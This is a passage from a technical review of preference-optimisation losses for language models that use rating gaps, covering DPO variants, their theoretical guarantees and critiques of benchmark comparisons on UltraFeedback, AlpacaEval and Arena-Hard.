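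The proof needs only two models and two prompts, and the prompts can come from the example pairs. Suppose model A writes the better response in the wide pair and the worse one in the close pair, while model B does the reverse. If a rating point is worth the same on both prompts, A is the better model, because it gains 3 points on one prompt and loses 0.5 on the other. A second developer who ranks the responses in the same order but puts the 0.5-point gap on the wide pair and the 3-point gap on the close pair would prefer B. Both developers produce identical preference labels, so any algorithm that uses only those labels gives them the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

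We can also check how the losses from earlier sections handle this trade-off. Let model A have a policy gap of h = 1 on the wide pair and h = −1 on the close pair, and let model B have the reverse. The table shows each loss summed over the two pairs. Training favours the model with the lower total in each row, but totals in different rows are not comparable.

| Loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
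| DPO | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| RDPO, β/β₁ = 1 | 3.83 | 4.49 |
| Soft label, γ = 1 | 1.30 | 1.96 |
| Squared | 6.25 | 16.25 |
| Margin Adaptive DPO, τ = 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.37 |

DPO's loss is the same for both models. Three of the losses that use the rating gap g are lower for A, as they should be, but Margin Adaptive DPO's loss is lower for B because it gives the close pair more weight.

The theorem also applies when the ratings come from a reward model trained only on preference labels, because such ratings add no new judgements. Whitfill and Slocum therefore include ODPO and REBEL among the methods it affects.

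### Whether noisy choices reveal the sizes

The theorem treats a label as a fixed fact about which response is better, but real choices are noisy. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right and every pair had many labels, the developer could recover all the differences in reward, and the impossibility result would no longer apply.

Whitfill and Slocum answer that most pairs have a single label and that near-unanimous choices can differ greatly in importance, both points covered in the first section. They also asked people how much they would pay for one response over another, and found that the amounts had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This last point is the weakest, because the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution for repeated impressions of one pair, whereas their distribution pools thousands of pairs whose true gaps differ.

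A stronger objection is that judges are less consistent on vague prompts. If a vague prompt makes them six times as noisy, they will agree 62% of the time on a pair of responses whose rewards differ by 3, the same rate as for a pair that differs by 0.5 on a clear prompt. The two pairs would then have the same fitted gap even with unlimited labels, and a developer who relied on it would undervalue improvements on the vague prompt.

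### What the numbers must measure

Data are cardinal if the sizes of the numbers carry meaning as well as their order. Whitfill and Slocum use a standard result from decision theory to work out which sizes a developer needs. If the developer's preferences over models satisfy four conditions (they are complete, transitive, continuous and independent), then some reward function r represents them: the developer prefers whichever model has the higher expected reward, summed over prompts. Two reward functions represent the same preferences exactly when

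r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The shift b can differ between prompts, but the scale a must be the same for all of them. So the developer needs to know the reward differences within each prompt on a scale common to all prompts, which is the form rating gaps take. The developer does not need to know the overall quality of the responses, which g leaves out, because the theorem assumes that the data cover every pair of responses to every prompt, so two poor responses would also appear in comparisons with better ones.

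Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with such data, a two-step procedure always selects the developer's most preferred model. The procedure fits a reward function to the stated amounts by least squares, then chooses the feasible model with the highest total reward. Besides full coverage, the proof assumes that the stated amounts equal the true differences and that a dollar is worth the same in every comparison. It gives no guarantee for a finite set of noisy answers. The theorem also concerns only one developer's preferences, so it does not establish how to combine the judgements of people who disagree.

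Ordinary ratings meet these conditions less well than money might. Whitfill and Slocum point out that 5 on a five-point scale does not mean five times as good as 1. A gap of a given size also has to mean the same thing across prompts. A judge might rate two poems three points apart and two answers about a drug dose three points apart. A loss that uses g treats these gaps as equal, although the difference between the drug answers matters far more.

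The squared loss differs from the theorem in another way. Whitfill and Slocum write their method as a DPO-style loss that fits h directly to the stated amount, but this version requires that the model can represent the exact optimum. If the model can't match every gap, least squares finds the closest match, which may not be the feasible model with the highest reward.

### How many pairs DPO needs

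The results on learning speed assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. Viano and colleagues measure a method by its shortfall, which is how far the trained model falls below the best one on the reward objective with its KL penalty. For DPO, they give the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall ≤ constant × √(C_max · E_DPO), where E_DPO = constant × R² · e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / N.

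N is the number of pairs, and |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. The exponential factor, e^(4R), has the largest effect on the bound. Raising R by one unit multiplies this factor by about 55, so the bound requires at least 55 times as many pairs to guarantee the same shortfall.

The coverage coefficient C measures how well the training data represent the responses a model would write. For a model π, it is the average of π(y|x) / π_data(y|x) over responses from π, where π_data is the model that wrote the training responses. If π_data writes two responses equally often and π always writes the first, C is 2. If π always writes a response that π_data produces once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000. C_max is the largest C among all the models that training could produce, including ones a developer would never want.

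The exponential comes from the shape of the logistic function, which flattens as the gap grows. A reward difference of 6 gives a choice probability of 99.75%, and a difference of 9 gives 99.99%. Telling them apart requires enough judgements to observe the rare cases in which a judge picks the worse response. The next table shows how many independent judgements of one pair are needed to estimate its true gap with a standard error of 0.5. The ratings measure the gap directly, with a noise variance of V = 1.

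| True gap | Choice probability | Labels needed | Ratings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 17 | 4 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 89 | 4 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 1,600 | 4 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 32,000 | 4 |

The noise in a rating does not depend on the size of the gap, so the last column stays the same.

### The bound for ML-RDPO

The bound for ML-RDPO reflects this contrast. ML-RDPO treats the label and the rating gap as two noisy measurements of the same reward difference. The proof of the bound has three main steps.

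1. The shortfall is at most about √(C_max · E), where E is the average squared error in the reward differences that the model has learned. The coverage coefficient carries the error from the training responses over to the responses that the model writes.
2. A standard theorem on maximum likelihood shows that the fitted model predicts the labels and ratings well. The distance between the predicted and true distributions of this feedback is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N. (The distance is the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities.)
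3. The last step converts this distance back into an error in reward. For labels, the conversion multiplies it by up to 16e^(4R)R², because two very different rewards can give almost the same choice probability. For ratings with normally distributed noise, the factor is only 2R² + 4V.

Since the model learns from both, the smaller factor applies:

E ≤ min{2R² + 4V, 16e^(4R)R²} × 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N.

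For R = 3 and V = 1, the rating factor is 2 × 9 + 4 = 22, and the label factor is 16 × e¹² × 9, or about 2.3 × 10⁷. The bound on the error is therefore about a million times smaller with ratings, and the bound on the shortfall, which involves the square root, is about a thousand times smaller. The theorem in the paper's main text has e^R where the proof has e^(4R). With e^R, the label factor would be about 2,900, but the proof supports only the larger figure.

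If some ratings are missing, each factor is divided by the share of pairs that have that kind of feedback. With ratings for half the pairs and labels for all, the rating factor doubles to 44 and still determines the bound. The same technique gives a bound with R² + V for Distilled DPO, which uses no labels. In theory, then, the labels in ML-RDPO mainly protect against very noisy ratings.

### Why these are not measured speeds

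Each bound is an upper limit on an error, and the real error can be far smaller. The table of judgements gives a sense of how loose the bounds are. A pair with a true gap of 3 needs 89 labels or 4 ratings, a ratio of about 22, whereas the bounds differ by a factor of a million.

Taken literally, the bounds would also favour almost worthless ratings over labels. At R = 3, the rating factor stays below the label factor until V reaches about 5.9 million, which means a typical error of 2,400 points on a reward scale of 0 to 3. In the single-pair calculation, by contrast, a rating of the wide pair is less informative than a label once V exceeds 22.

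For a large language model, neither bound rules out anything. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has log |Π| ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁰. With 100,000 pairs, R = 3 and V = 1, the bound with ratings allows an average squared error of at least 3.4 × 10⁷, but the squared error cannot exceed 36 when reward differences lie between −3 and 3. Viano and colleagues note that a covering number, which treats nearly identical models as one, can replace |Π|. This would lower the bound, but they do not estimate by how much.

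It is also unclear whether the exponential is unavoidable for methods that use only labels. Huang and colleagues call it an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model, and their own bound has it too. Viano and colleagues say more cautiously that it is conjectured to be unavoidable when the data are fixed. Other researchers have shown that generating new responses during training can confine it to less important terms of the bound. So the proofs establish a better guarantee for methods that use ratings, and because the logistic function flattens, there is good reason to expect some real gain when gaps are large.

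### The bound for RDPO

RDPO subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside the DPO loss. Its guarantee makes no assumption about how the noise in the ratings is distributed. Let E_rat be the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward difference, over pairs of responses from π_data. With the right choice of β₁, Viano and colleagues prove that

shortfall ≤ constant × √(C_max · min{E_DPO, E_rat}).

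The trained model in effect maximises a weighted average of two rewards, the one it learns from the labels and the ratings themselves. If the ratings have weight α, the squared error of the average is at most

2(1 − α)² · E_DPO + 2α² · E_rat.

The best α gives more weight to the more accurate source. If E_DPO is 4 and E_rat is 1, then α = 0.8 and the error is at most 1.6. If the ratings are very bad, say E_rat = 100, α falls to 0.04 and the error is at most 7.7. That is nearly twice E_DPO, and even worse ratings can't push the bound above twice E_DPO.

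RDPO's gain is largest when data are scarce. E_DPO shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but E_rat does not, because collecting more ratings from the same biased judge does not correct the bias. Beyond some number of pairs, E_DPO is smaller than E_rat and RDPO's bound follows DPO's. ML-RDPO's bound keeps improving as pairs are added because it assumes that errors in the ratings average out to zero. If a judge consistently overrates long responses, this assumption fails and the bound no longer applies.

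E_rat also depends on units. If a rating point were worth 0.3 units of reward, even perfectly consistent ratings would have a squared error of (3 − 0.9)² = 4.4 on the wide pair and 0.12 on the close pair.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees for RDPO and ML-RDPO

Both guarantees require that the model can represent the exact optimum for every reward function with values in the allowed range. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers nearly the opposite case, where a limited feasible set forces trade-offs between prompts. The speed results therefore do not show which losses make good trade-offs when a model lacks the capacity to fit every pair. Both proofs also restrict training to models whose learned reward differences stay between −R and R, which the plain losses do not enforce.

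For RDPO, the theorem sets β₁ = β · E_rat / E_DPO, so the developer has to know the size of both errors. Measuring E_rat would require the true rewards. Viano and colleagues instead tried several values of β₁ on one model and chose 0.1, the same as β, which by the formula means that the errors from labels and ratings are equal. If the DPO bound were realistic, its exponential would make β₁ much smaller than 0.1.

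The RDPO guarantee also uses the smaller penalty coefficient from the section on margin losses, β′ = ββ₁/(β + β₁). At β = β₁ = 0.1, β′ is 0.05, so the theorem compares RDPO with the best model under half the usual penalty. As the ratings become more accurate, β₁ falls, and the penalty approaches zero if β stays fixed. A developer can avoid this by choosing β′ first, as the general algorithm in the paper's appendix does. For β′ = 0.1 and α = 0.8, this gives β = β′/(1 − α) = 0.5 and β₁ = β′/α = 0.125. The main experiments kept β at 0.1, so they do not test the version that holds the penalty constant.

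ML-RDPO keeps the original penalty but needs the assumptions used to derive it, which are that rating gaps are normally distributed around the true difference and that their noise is independent of the label noise. UltraFeedback violates the independence assumption. The RDPO proof can handle this dependence by allowing for every reward function that the ratings might reflect, which roughly doubles the log |Π| term.

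### Replacing worst-case coverage with χ²

Using ratings does not change the coefficient C_max. Huang and colleagues show that adding a χ² penalty can replace C_max with C*, the coverage of the model against which the trained model is compared, such as the best model.

A small example shows why the KL penalty is not enough. Suppose the training responses to a prompt come from the reference model, which writes response A half of the time, B just under half, and C once in 10,000 attempts. Their true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. C is so rare in the data that a few misleading labels give it an estimated reward of 3. With β = 0.1, the optimal model under the KL penalty writes C about 80% of the time, compared with only about 0.1% under the combined penalty of χPO. C_π would be 2 for a model that always wrote A and 10,000 for one that always wrote C, and DPO's bound depends on the larger value.

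The two penalties differ because the χ² divergence is (C_π − 1)/2. It therefore rises in direct proportion to the coverage coefficient, whereas the KL divergence can grow as slowly as its logarithm. In the proof, the error in judging a model π is at most √(C_π · E), which is never more than βC_π/2 + E/(2β). The penalty subtracts the same βC_π/2 for the trained model, so that model's coverage cancels. Only the coverage of the comparison model remains, and the bound becomes

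shortfall ≤ constant × R · e^(2R) · √(C* · log(|Π|/δ) / N).

The shortfall is measured in true reward, without the penalty, and the formula assumes that learned reward differences stay within 2R. The guarantee holds for any comparison model that the data cover well. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, so with enough data χPO should never end up much worse than its starting point.

The best β for this bound depends on C*, which the developer does not know. If β is set without knowing C*, the bound scales with C* instead of its square root, so a C* of 100 multiplies the bound by 100 instead of 10. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve this kind of guarantee for general preferences, which need not be consistent with any reward function.

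Viano and colleagues prove the same replacement for RDPO and ML-RDPO with a χ² term. Their proof assumes that the reference model generated the training responses, which is false when a data set contains other models' outputs. The strongest theorems use both ratings and a χ² term, because χ² alone does not remove the exponential from the label-only bound and ratings alone do not remove the coverage coefficient.

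### Whether a low loss implies a correct ranking

*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) studies a simpler target, the share of pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order. This ranking error ignores the size of each gap, so models A and B from the first example both have an error of 50%, although one is clearly better. The results are still relevant to rating gaps because they concern margins.

A loss is consistent if bringing it close to its lowest achievable value also brings the ranking error close to its lowest value. Mohri and Zhong prove that DPO's loss is not consistent for certain classes of model. In these classes, for any small positive number ε, there is a pair on which every model's two scores differ by less than ε. Suppose every available model has a policy gap between −0.01 and 0.01 on some pair. The lowest possible DPO loss on that pair is then 0.688, and a model with a policy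 gap of 0 has a loss of 0.693. This model's loss is within 0.005 of the lowest possible value, but the model does not rank the pair correctly.

Mohri and Zhong's abstract describes this as a case in which the loss can fall to zero while the ranking error stays high, but the theorem is about how far the loss is from its lowest achievable value. If the DPO loss itself approaches zero, every pair must be in the right order, because a wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least 0.693. Their positive theorem uses this fact to show that ordinary DPO is consistent on a finite set of pairs that the model can rank perfectly, if the model can scale up its outputs without limit. Language models may be closer to this case than to the negative one, since training can usually widen a small policy gap.

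They then show that margins give better guarantees. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least m, the excess ranking error would be at most the excess loss divided by m. A neural network can't satisfy this condition if its output varies continuously and its preference between two responses changes with the prompt, because the policy gap has to pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin into the loss, as −log σ(h − m), and prove that

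excess ranking error ≤ excess loss / log(1 + e^m) + A.

The bound leaves out a correction for how well one model can fit all pairs at once. This correction is zero for a single pair. The term A is the penalty for requiring a margin that the models may be unable to reach. It is large in the example that motivates the margin, where no policy gap can exceed 0.01 and A is 0.997 for m = 3, compared with 0.993 for m = 0. The theorem shows that margins can help a model that can reach them, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that margins are necessary.

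### Consistency with margins based on ratings

Mohri and Zhong extend the result to margins that differ between pairs. Their main proposal bases the margin on the difference in meaning between the two responses, so near-synonyms have a small margin. They also suggest a margin proportional to the gap between a teacher model's ratings of the two responses, which resembles RDPO and the version of ODPO that uses the raw gap. Two details limit how far the theorem supports those losses.

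The theorem divides each pair's loss by log(1 + e^m), so that a pair with h = 0 always counts as 1. With m = g, the gradient weights at the start of training are 0.64 for the close pair and 0.31 for the wide pair, compared with 0.62 and 0.95 for RDPO at β/β₁ = 1. The weighting that gives the cleanest guarantee reverses RDPO's emphasis on wide gaps because the target counts all ranking mistakes as equally bad.

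The margins also differ when people chose the lower-rated response. Mohri and Zhong use the absolute size of the gap, so their margin stays positive, whereas RDPO's becomes negative. If people chose the lower-rated response in the wide pair, −log σ(h − m) with Mohri and Zhong's margin would favour that response with a starting weight of 0.95, compared with 0.05 in RDPO.

A margin can come from the reference model instead of ratings. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives one from a constrained version of the RLHF objective. This margin is proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x), so it is large when the reference model assigns both responses low probability. If the reference model assigned the same probabilities to the responses in both example pairs, the margins would be the same.

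Mohri and Zhong's last group of results concerns models whose policy gap cannot exceed some limit K. If the margin is larger than K, the bound on the ranking error has a floor that more data cannot remove. With K = 3 and a margin of 12, which RDPO sets for the wide pair at β/β₁ = 4, the floor is 0.75 for the logistic loss, 0.59 for a squared hinge loss and 0.46 for a cubic one. The squared and cubic losses penalise a missed margin more steeply, and Mohri and Zhong recommend steeper losses for models with limited capacity because the floor is lower. The actual ranking error can be much lower than the floor. For example, a model that reaches h = 3 on every pair misses a margin of 12 each time but still ranks every pair correctly.

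## Controlled comparisons on benchmarks

A controlled comparison of losses keeps the starting model, data set and amount of training fixed, and changes only the loss. Each trained model answers the same test prompts. A judge, usually a strong language model, compares each answer with an opponent model's answer to the same prompt, and the trained model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. A win rate means little unless the opponent is named, because 20% against GPT-4 can be a better result than 60% against the starting model.

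The two standard prompt sets are AlpacaEval, which has 805 fairly ordinary instructions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder prompts selected from questions that people asked models on a public comparison site. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 20%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so two models need to differ by up to 4 points before the choice of prompts becomes an unlikely explanation. This calculation leaves out variation from the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. Measuring that variation requires several training runs per loss, which few of these studies did.

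### What UltraFeedback contains

Most of the comparisons train on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. GPT-4 rated the responses on criteria such as helpfulness and instruction following, and these ratings determine both the preference label and the rating gap g. Comparing DPO with a rating loss on this data therefore tests whether it helps to use the size of the rating difference, which DPO discards. It does not test whether ratings add information independent of the labels, and a mistaken rating corrupts both the label and the gap.

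In Kim and colleagues' copy of the data, 94% of pairs have a rating gap above 0, 58% above 1 and 35% above 2. The remaining 6% are presumably ties, whose labels are arbitrary. The typical gap is a little over one point, between the close pair (g = 0.5) and the wide pair (g = 3).

### Early results for ODPO and MMPO

Amini and colleagues reported in 2024 that ODPO outperformed DPO, especially when preference pairs were scarce. Khorasani and colleagues re-ran the method on newer models in 2026, with an offset proportional to the strength of the preference. ODPO won 52.81% of 800 comparisons with DPO when both started from an 8-billion-parameter model and 51.38% when both started from a 1-billion-parameter model, but neither result is clearly different from 50%.

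MMPO's lead over DPO on the conversation test MT-bench was larger when Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B were trained on the Reddit preferences than when they were trained on UltraFeedback. For Gemma 2B, the lead was 0.44 points with the Reddit preferences and 0.01 with UltraFeedback. For Llama 3 8B trained on UltraFeedback, it was 0.17.

The UltraFeedback differences are probably too small to interpret. In one control, Kim and colleagues removed the 6% of pairs without a positive gap, and DPO's score with Gemma 7B fell from 7.40 to 6.93. A good part of that fall is probably chance, because those pairs contain almost no information about quality. Yet the fall of 0.47 points is more than three times MMPO's lead of 0.13 for the same model. Sun and colleagues also found MT-bench too noisy to distinguish two training sets that differed clearly on their other measures.

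The Reddit result is more convincing, but a simpler method achieves most of the gain. DPO trained only on pairs more than 5 votes apart scored 7.08, four-fifths of the way from ordinary DPO (6.49) to MMPO (7.23). Much of MMPO's advantage on noisy data may therefore come from giving less weight to pairs with small score gaps. On UltraFeedback, where the labels are cleaner, every such filter lowered DPO's score.

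Kim and colleagues also tested how well the trained models' implicit rewards identify the better of two responses. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, Gemma 7B scored 75.6% after MMPO and 73.0% after DPO. On one part of the benchmark, MMPO also halved the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.198 to 0.097. We would expect this from a loss with finite targets, but it reflects how well the model judges text, which is a different skill from writing it.

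### RDPO against six baselines

Viano and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of losses that use rating gaps. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback. Zephyr-7B is derived from Mistral-7B, so the comparison covers only two model families.

The experiments compared the paper's own methods (RDPO, Ratings IPO and ML-RDPO) with six baselines. Of the baselines, DPO, IPO and SimPO use only labels, Distilled DPO uses only ratings, and RPO and MaPPO use both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every model's answers against GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which gives six comparisons across the three starting models.

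RDPO came first in three of the six comparisons and second or third in the others. On AlpacaEval, ML-RDPO was best for Mistral and Zephyr, and RPO was best for Llama, so RDPO's three wins must all have been on Arena-Hard. The best method in every comparison used both labels and ratings, though on UltraFeedback this amounts to using the ratings twice.

They also compared the trained models directly with one another. RDPO had high win rates against every other method from all three starting points. ML-RDPO did even better for Zephyr and Mistral but slightly worse for Llama, where IPO and RPO were strong competitors. They ran the judge twice independently for each pair of models, and the two win rates did not add up to 100%, so some of the remaining differences come from noise in the judge.

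One strength of this design is that GPT-4 rated the training data and Claude judged the results, so a method could not win merely by learning the judge's preferences from its ratings. However, the win rates are reported without response lengths or a correction for length, which is a weakness because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers. If GPT-4's ratings share that tendency, a loss that gives more weight to wide gaps could raise its win rate partly by making answers longer.

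### The tuning runs and their opponent

Viano and colleagues chose β₁ for RDPO and V for ML-RDPO by trying five values of each on Zephyr-7B. With smaller values, the methods rely more on the ratings. The table gives the AlpacaEval win rates, with standard errors in brackets.

| RDPO | Win rate (%) | ML-RDPO | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ = 1 | 11.68 (1.13) | V = 1 | 2.43 (0.54) |
| β₁ = 1/10 | 23.38 (1.49) | V = 1/10 | 17.68 (1.40) |
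| β₁ = 1/40 | 17.83 (1.35) | V = 1/50 | 19.07 (1.38) |
| β₁ = 1/100 | 16.04 (1.30) | V = 1/100 | 23.45 (1.49) |
| β₁ = 1/125 | 15.17 (1.27) | V = 1/200 | 19.59 (1.40) |
| Starting model | 15.11 (1.26) | | |

The paper's caption describes these as win rates against the reference model, which is the starting model. That can't be right, because the starting model scores 15.11% and would score about 50% against itself. The caption would also mean that every trained model in the table was far worse than the model it started from. The opponent was almost certainly GPT-4, as in the main comparison, although the paper does not name it for these runs. If so, the best RDPO setting raised Zephyr's win rate against GPT-4 by about 8 points.

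With β₁ = 1 and β = 0.1, the margin is only 0.05 for the close pair and 0.3 for the wide pair, so RDPO is almost the same as DPO. RDPO with these settings finished more than 3 points below the starting model. DPO used the same β and learning rate (10⁻⁶) in the main comparison, so it may well have made Zephyr worse too. If so, RDPO's lead partly reflects poor settings for DPO.

The methods were not tuned equally. RDPO and ML-RDPO were each tuned over five values, while most baselines kept β = 0.1 and the common learning rate. Distilled DPO and IPO used lower learning rates, and IPO also used a larger β and length normalisation. The value 0.1 seems to be only a convention, since in other studies Khorasani and colleagues used β = 0.05 for DPO, and Sun and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.01 for RPO. Accurate ratings in RDPO have much the same effect as a smaller β, so the most useful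 missing control is DPO with β = 0.05.

Choosing settings on AlpacaEval also favours RDPO and ML-RDPO on that benchmark, at least for Zephyr. If all five values were equally good, picking the highest score would raise the result by up to about 1.7 points by chance. The Arena-Hard results for Llama and Mistral do not have this problem, because neither the benchmark nor the starting model was used in tuning. RDPO came first in both, which is the paper's best evidence for it.

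ML-RDPO lost nearly all of its comparisons at V = 1, for no obvious reason. At the start of training, the rating term's gradient is 0.5 for the close pair and 3 for the wide pair, compared with 0.5 for the label term, so neither term overwhelms the other. We would therefore expect a result between those of DPO and Distilled DPO. The standard errors cover only the choice of prompts, so without repeated runs we cannot tell whether V = 1 is a bad setting or this one run failed.

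### Corrupted and missing ratings

Viano and colleagues tested swapped ratings on Llama-3.1-8B, where RDPO still performed well at β₁ = 1/10 but not at β₁ = 1/40. The labels stayed correct, which made the test easier than one with real rating errors. In UltraFeedback, if GPT-4 had rated the worse response higher, the label would also have been wrong, and no value of β₁ could have corrected it. The swaps better represent a data set in which people choose the preferred response and a language model supplies the ratings, and for such data the result supports trusting the ratings moderately.

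A second test added random noise with an average of zero to the ratings. The two values of β₁ gave similar win rates when the noise was small, and 1/10 was better when it was large. The pattern was the same with Mistral and Zephyr as starting models. The similar win rates at low noise seem inconsistent with the tuning runs, where the same two settings differed by 5.5 points on Zephyr with no added noise, unless the noise tests used Arena-Hard. Neither test covers judges that consistently overrate long or confident answers. Their errors do not cancel out over many pairs, whereas noise with an average of zero tends to.

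Viano and colleagues interpret the two tests as support for their theorem that there is always a β₁ that makes RDPO at least as good as DPO. The tests are consistent with it, but they cover only two values of β₁, and a developer with unreliable ratings would still have to find one that works.

ML-RDPO outperformed DPO with half of the ratings missing, but this may mainly show that ratings for about 30,000 pairs are enough to beat DPO, since the unrated pairs have much smaller gradients. Training on the rated half alone would have shown whether the unrated pairs contributed anything.

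### Smaller starting models

Viano and colleagues repeated the comparison with three SmolLM2 models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They retuned the baselines because the best settings for larger models often worked badly on these smaller ones. RPO and Ratings IPO were best at 135 million parameters, with RDPO third. The three were about equal at 360 million, and RDPO was clearly best at 1.7 billion. ML-RDPO was weaker than on the larger models but always improved on DPO and Distilled DPO.

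RDPO won more than 90% of its comparisons with the starting model at all three sizes. These win rates are less impressive because the starting models appear to be base versions not trained to follow instructions. Each method's score also comes from the epoch with the highest win rate against the starting model, which raises all the figures somewhat.

In the theory behind RDPO, β₁ depends on the accuracy of the ratings. Yet with the same ratings, the best value for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (0.005) was a twentieth of the value for Zephyr. Viano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain the difference, since it doesn't account for how training proceeds. A developer would have to tune β₁ again for each size of model.

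### Strength judgements from people

Khorasani and colleagues used human grades of preference strength, from 1 to 3, in place of rating gaps. Their main data set, HelpSteer3, has 36,299 usable comparisons. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 150 steps of 128 pairs each, about half of the data. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, then scored each model's answers against those of a DPO model trained for the same number of steps.

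Their full method changes DPO in three ways. It subtracts a margin equal to the strength grade, divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens (length normalisation), and divides the result by a learned scale for each prompt. It won 68.00% of comparisons with DPO on a panel of 400 prompts and 65.31% on a separate panel of 800. The second figure is more reliable because the researchers had used the first panel to choose among variants.

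They also ran the models on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 judging each answer against GPT-4-Turbo's. The score is a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4-Turbo's. The full method scored 21.62%, DPO 16.39% and SimPO 15.30%. Viano and colleagues used a different judge and opponent, so these figures are not comparable with theirs.

Only the margin uses the strength grade directly, so we can't tell from the headline result how much the grades help. The ablations, which leave out parts of the method, give some indication.

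| Loss | Margin from strength | Length normalisation | Learned scale | Win rate vs DPO, 400 prompts (%) | Win rate vs DPO, 800 prompts (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | no | 50.00 | 50.00 | 16.39 |
| Fixed-margin DPO | yes | no | no | 58.13 | 54.75 | 15.72 |
| Whole-residual loss | yes | no | yes | 59.38 | 55.81 | 16.98 |
| Constant scale | yes | yes | no | 62.00 | 56.56 | 17.83 |
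| Full method | yes | yes | yes | 68.00 | 65.31 | 21.62 |
| SimPO | no | yes | no | 61.00 | 58.94 | 15.30 |

On the 800-prompt panel, the margin alone brings the win rate to 54.75%, a gain about a third as large as the full method's lead over DPO. It brings no gain on AlpacaEval, and the same loss had a win rate of only 50.62% against DPO with a 1-billion-parameter starting model. The direct benefit of the strength grades in this study is therefore small and uncertain.

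Adding either length normalisation or the learned scale alone to the margin changes the 800-prompt result by less than 2 points, while adding both raises it by more than 10. The learned scale seems to work only on length-normalised rewards, which fits the concern that differences in response length distort it. The comparison is not entirely clean, because the whole-residual loss reused the smaller model's scale while the full method fitted a new one. In the most direct test of the scale, the full method won 57.69% of 800 comparisons against its constant-scale version (95% confidence interval 54.31% to 61.00%).

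No run has length normalisation and the reference model but no margin, so we cannot say what the strength grades add once rewards are length-normalised. The closest is SimPO, which uses length normalisation and the same margin for every pair but drops the reference model. It did better than the constant-scale loss on the 800-prompt panel without using strength grades. However, fitting the learned scale also uses the grades, so they may contribute indirectly to the full method's result.

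On the larger panel, the full method's answers were 96% as long as DPO's, so longer answers do not explain its lead. A weak DPO baseline does not explain it either, since DPO won 59.44% of comparisons with the untrained starting model, while the full method won 70.13%.

### How much of this could be tuning or chance

The full method also used more computation than DPO. Both trained a final model for 150 steps, but the full method also trained five pilot models, for a total of 1,133 steps, to fit its scale. A fairer comparison would have given DPO the same compute budget, for example to search for better settings.

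Khorasani and colleagues tuned most baselines, but only on the 1-billion-parameter model and over small grids. Settings chosen this way can fail on a larger model. The baseline β-DPO won 57.59% of comparisons with DPO on HelpSteer2 with the small model. With the 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3, it won 8.69%, and its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. Such a large drop is stronger evidence of unsuitable settings than of a weak loss.

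MMPO may also have been poorly tuned, because the best slope in the search was the largest value tried. That slope gives target probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999 for the three strength grades, so MMPO differs from DPO mainly on the weakest preferences. Yet it won only 45.75% of comparisons with DPO on the 800-prompt panel.

All the main results come from a single seed, but the study unintentionally shows how much similar runs can differ. The loss labelled ODPO subtracts 0.75 times the strength grade, and fixed-margin DPO subtracts the grade itself, so they are the same loss with slightly different margins. On AlpacaEval they scored 17.29% and 15.72%, with DPO in between. Differences of one or two points on this benchmark are therefore too small to interpret, although the full method's 5-point lead over DPO is harder to dismiss.

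A sweep over learning rates and training lengths on HelpSteer2 is also a reason for caution. Across six settings, the whole-residual loss won between 50.00% and 60.27% of comparisons with DPO, and the main results use the setting with the highest win rate. With only 224 test prompts, much of that spread could be chance. More reassuringly, repeating three earlier versions of the method with a second seed changed the win rates by less than one percentage point.

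### Ratings from the judge itself

Sun and colleagues avoided several of these problems by using the same reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, to rate the training responses and to judge the results, so the ratings contained no errors relative to the judge. This would usually be a flaw, since a method could win by learning the judge's quirks. They did it deliberately, to test which loss best optimises a known set of preferences, and every loss had access to the same judge's ratings.

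The researchers sampled several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from the starting model. For each prompt, they used the highest-rated response as the preferred one and a random other response as the rejected one. They tuned settings on separate prompts. They repeated the best run three times for the 8-billion-parameter model, but had the resources for only one run with 70 billion parameters. The table shows win rates against the starting model on prompts like those in training and on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

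| Loss | 8B, similar prompts (%) | 8B, AlpacaEval (%) | 70B, similar prompts (%) | 70B, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5 ± 1.2 | 71.6 ± 2.0 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| SimPO | 71.6 ± 1.1 | 72.0 ± 1.6 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| RPO (soft labels) | 69.1 ± 1.5 | 72.8 ± 0.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Squared loss | 63.3 ± 1.3 | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 73.7 |

RPO did no better than DPO, although RPO used the judge's exact rating gaps and DPO used only the order of the ratings. The squared loss used the same gaps as RPO and did clearly worse. These results, from a team at Nvidia, where RPO originated, are the most direct evidence that accurate rating gaps don't automatically improve a model.

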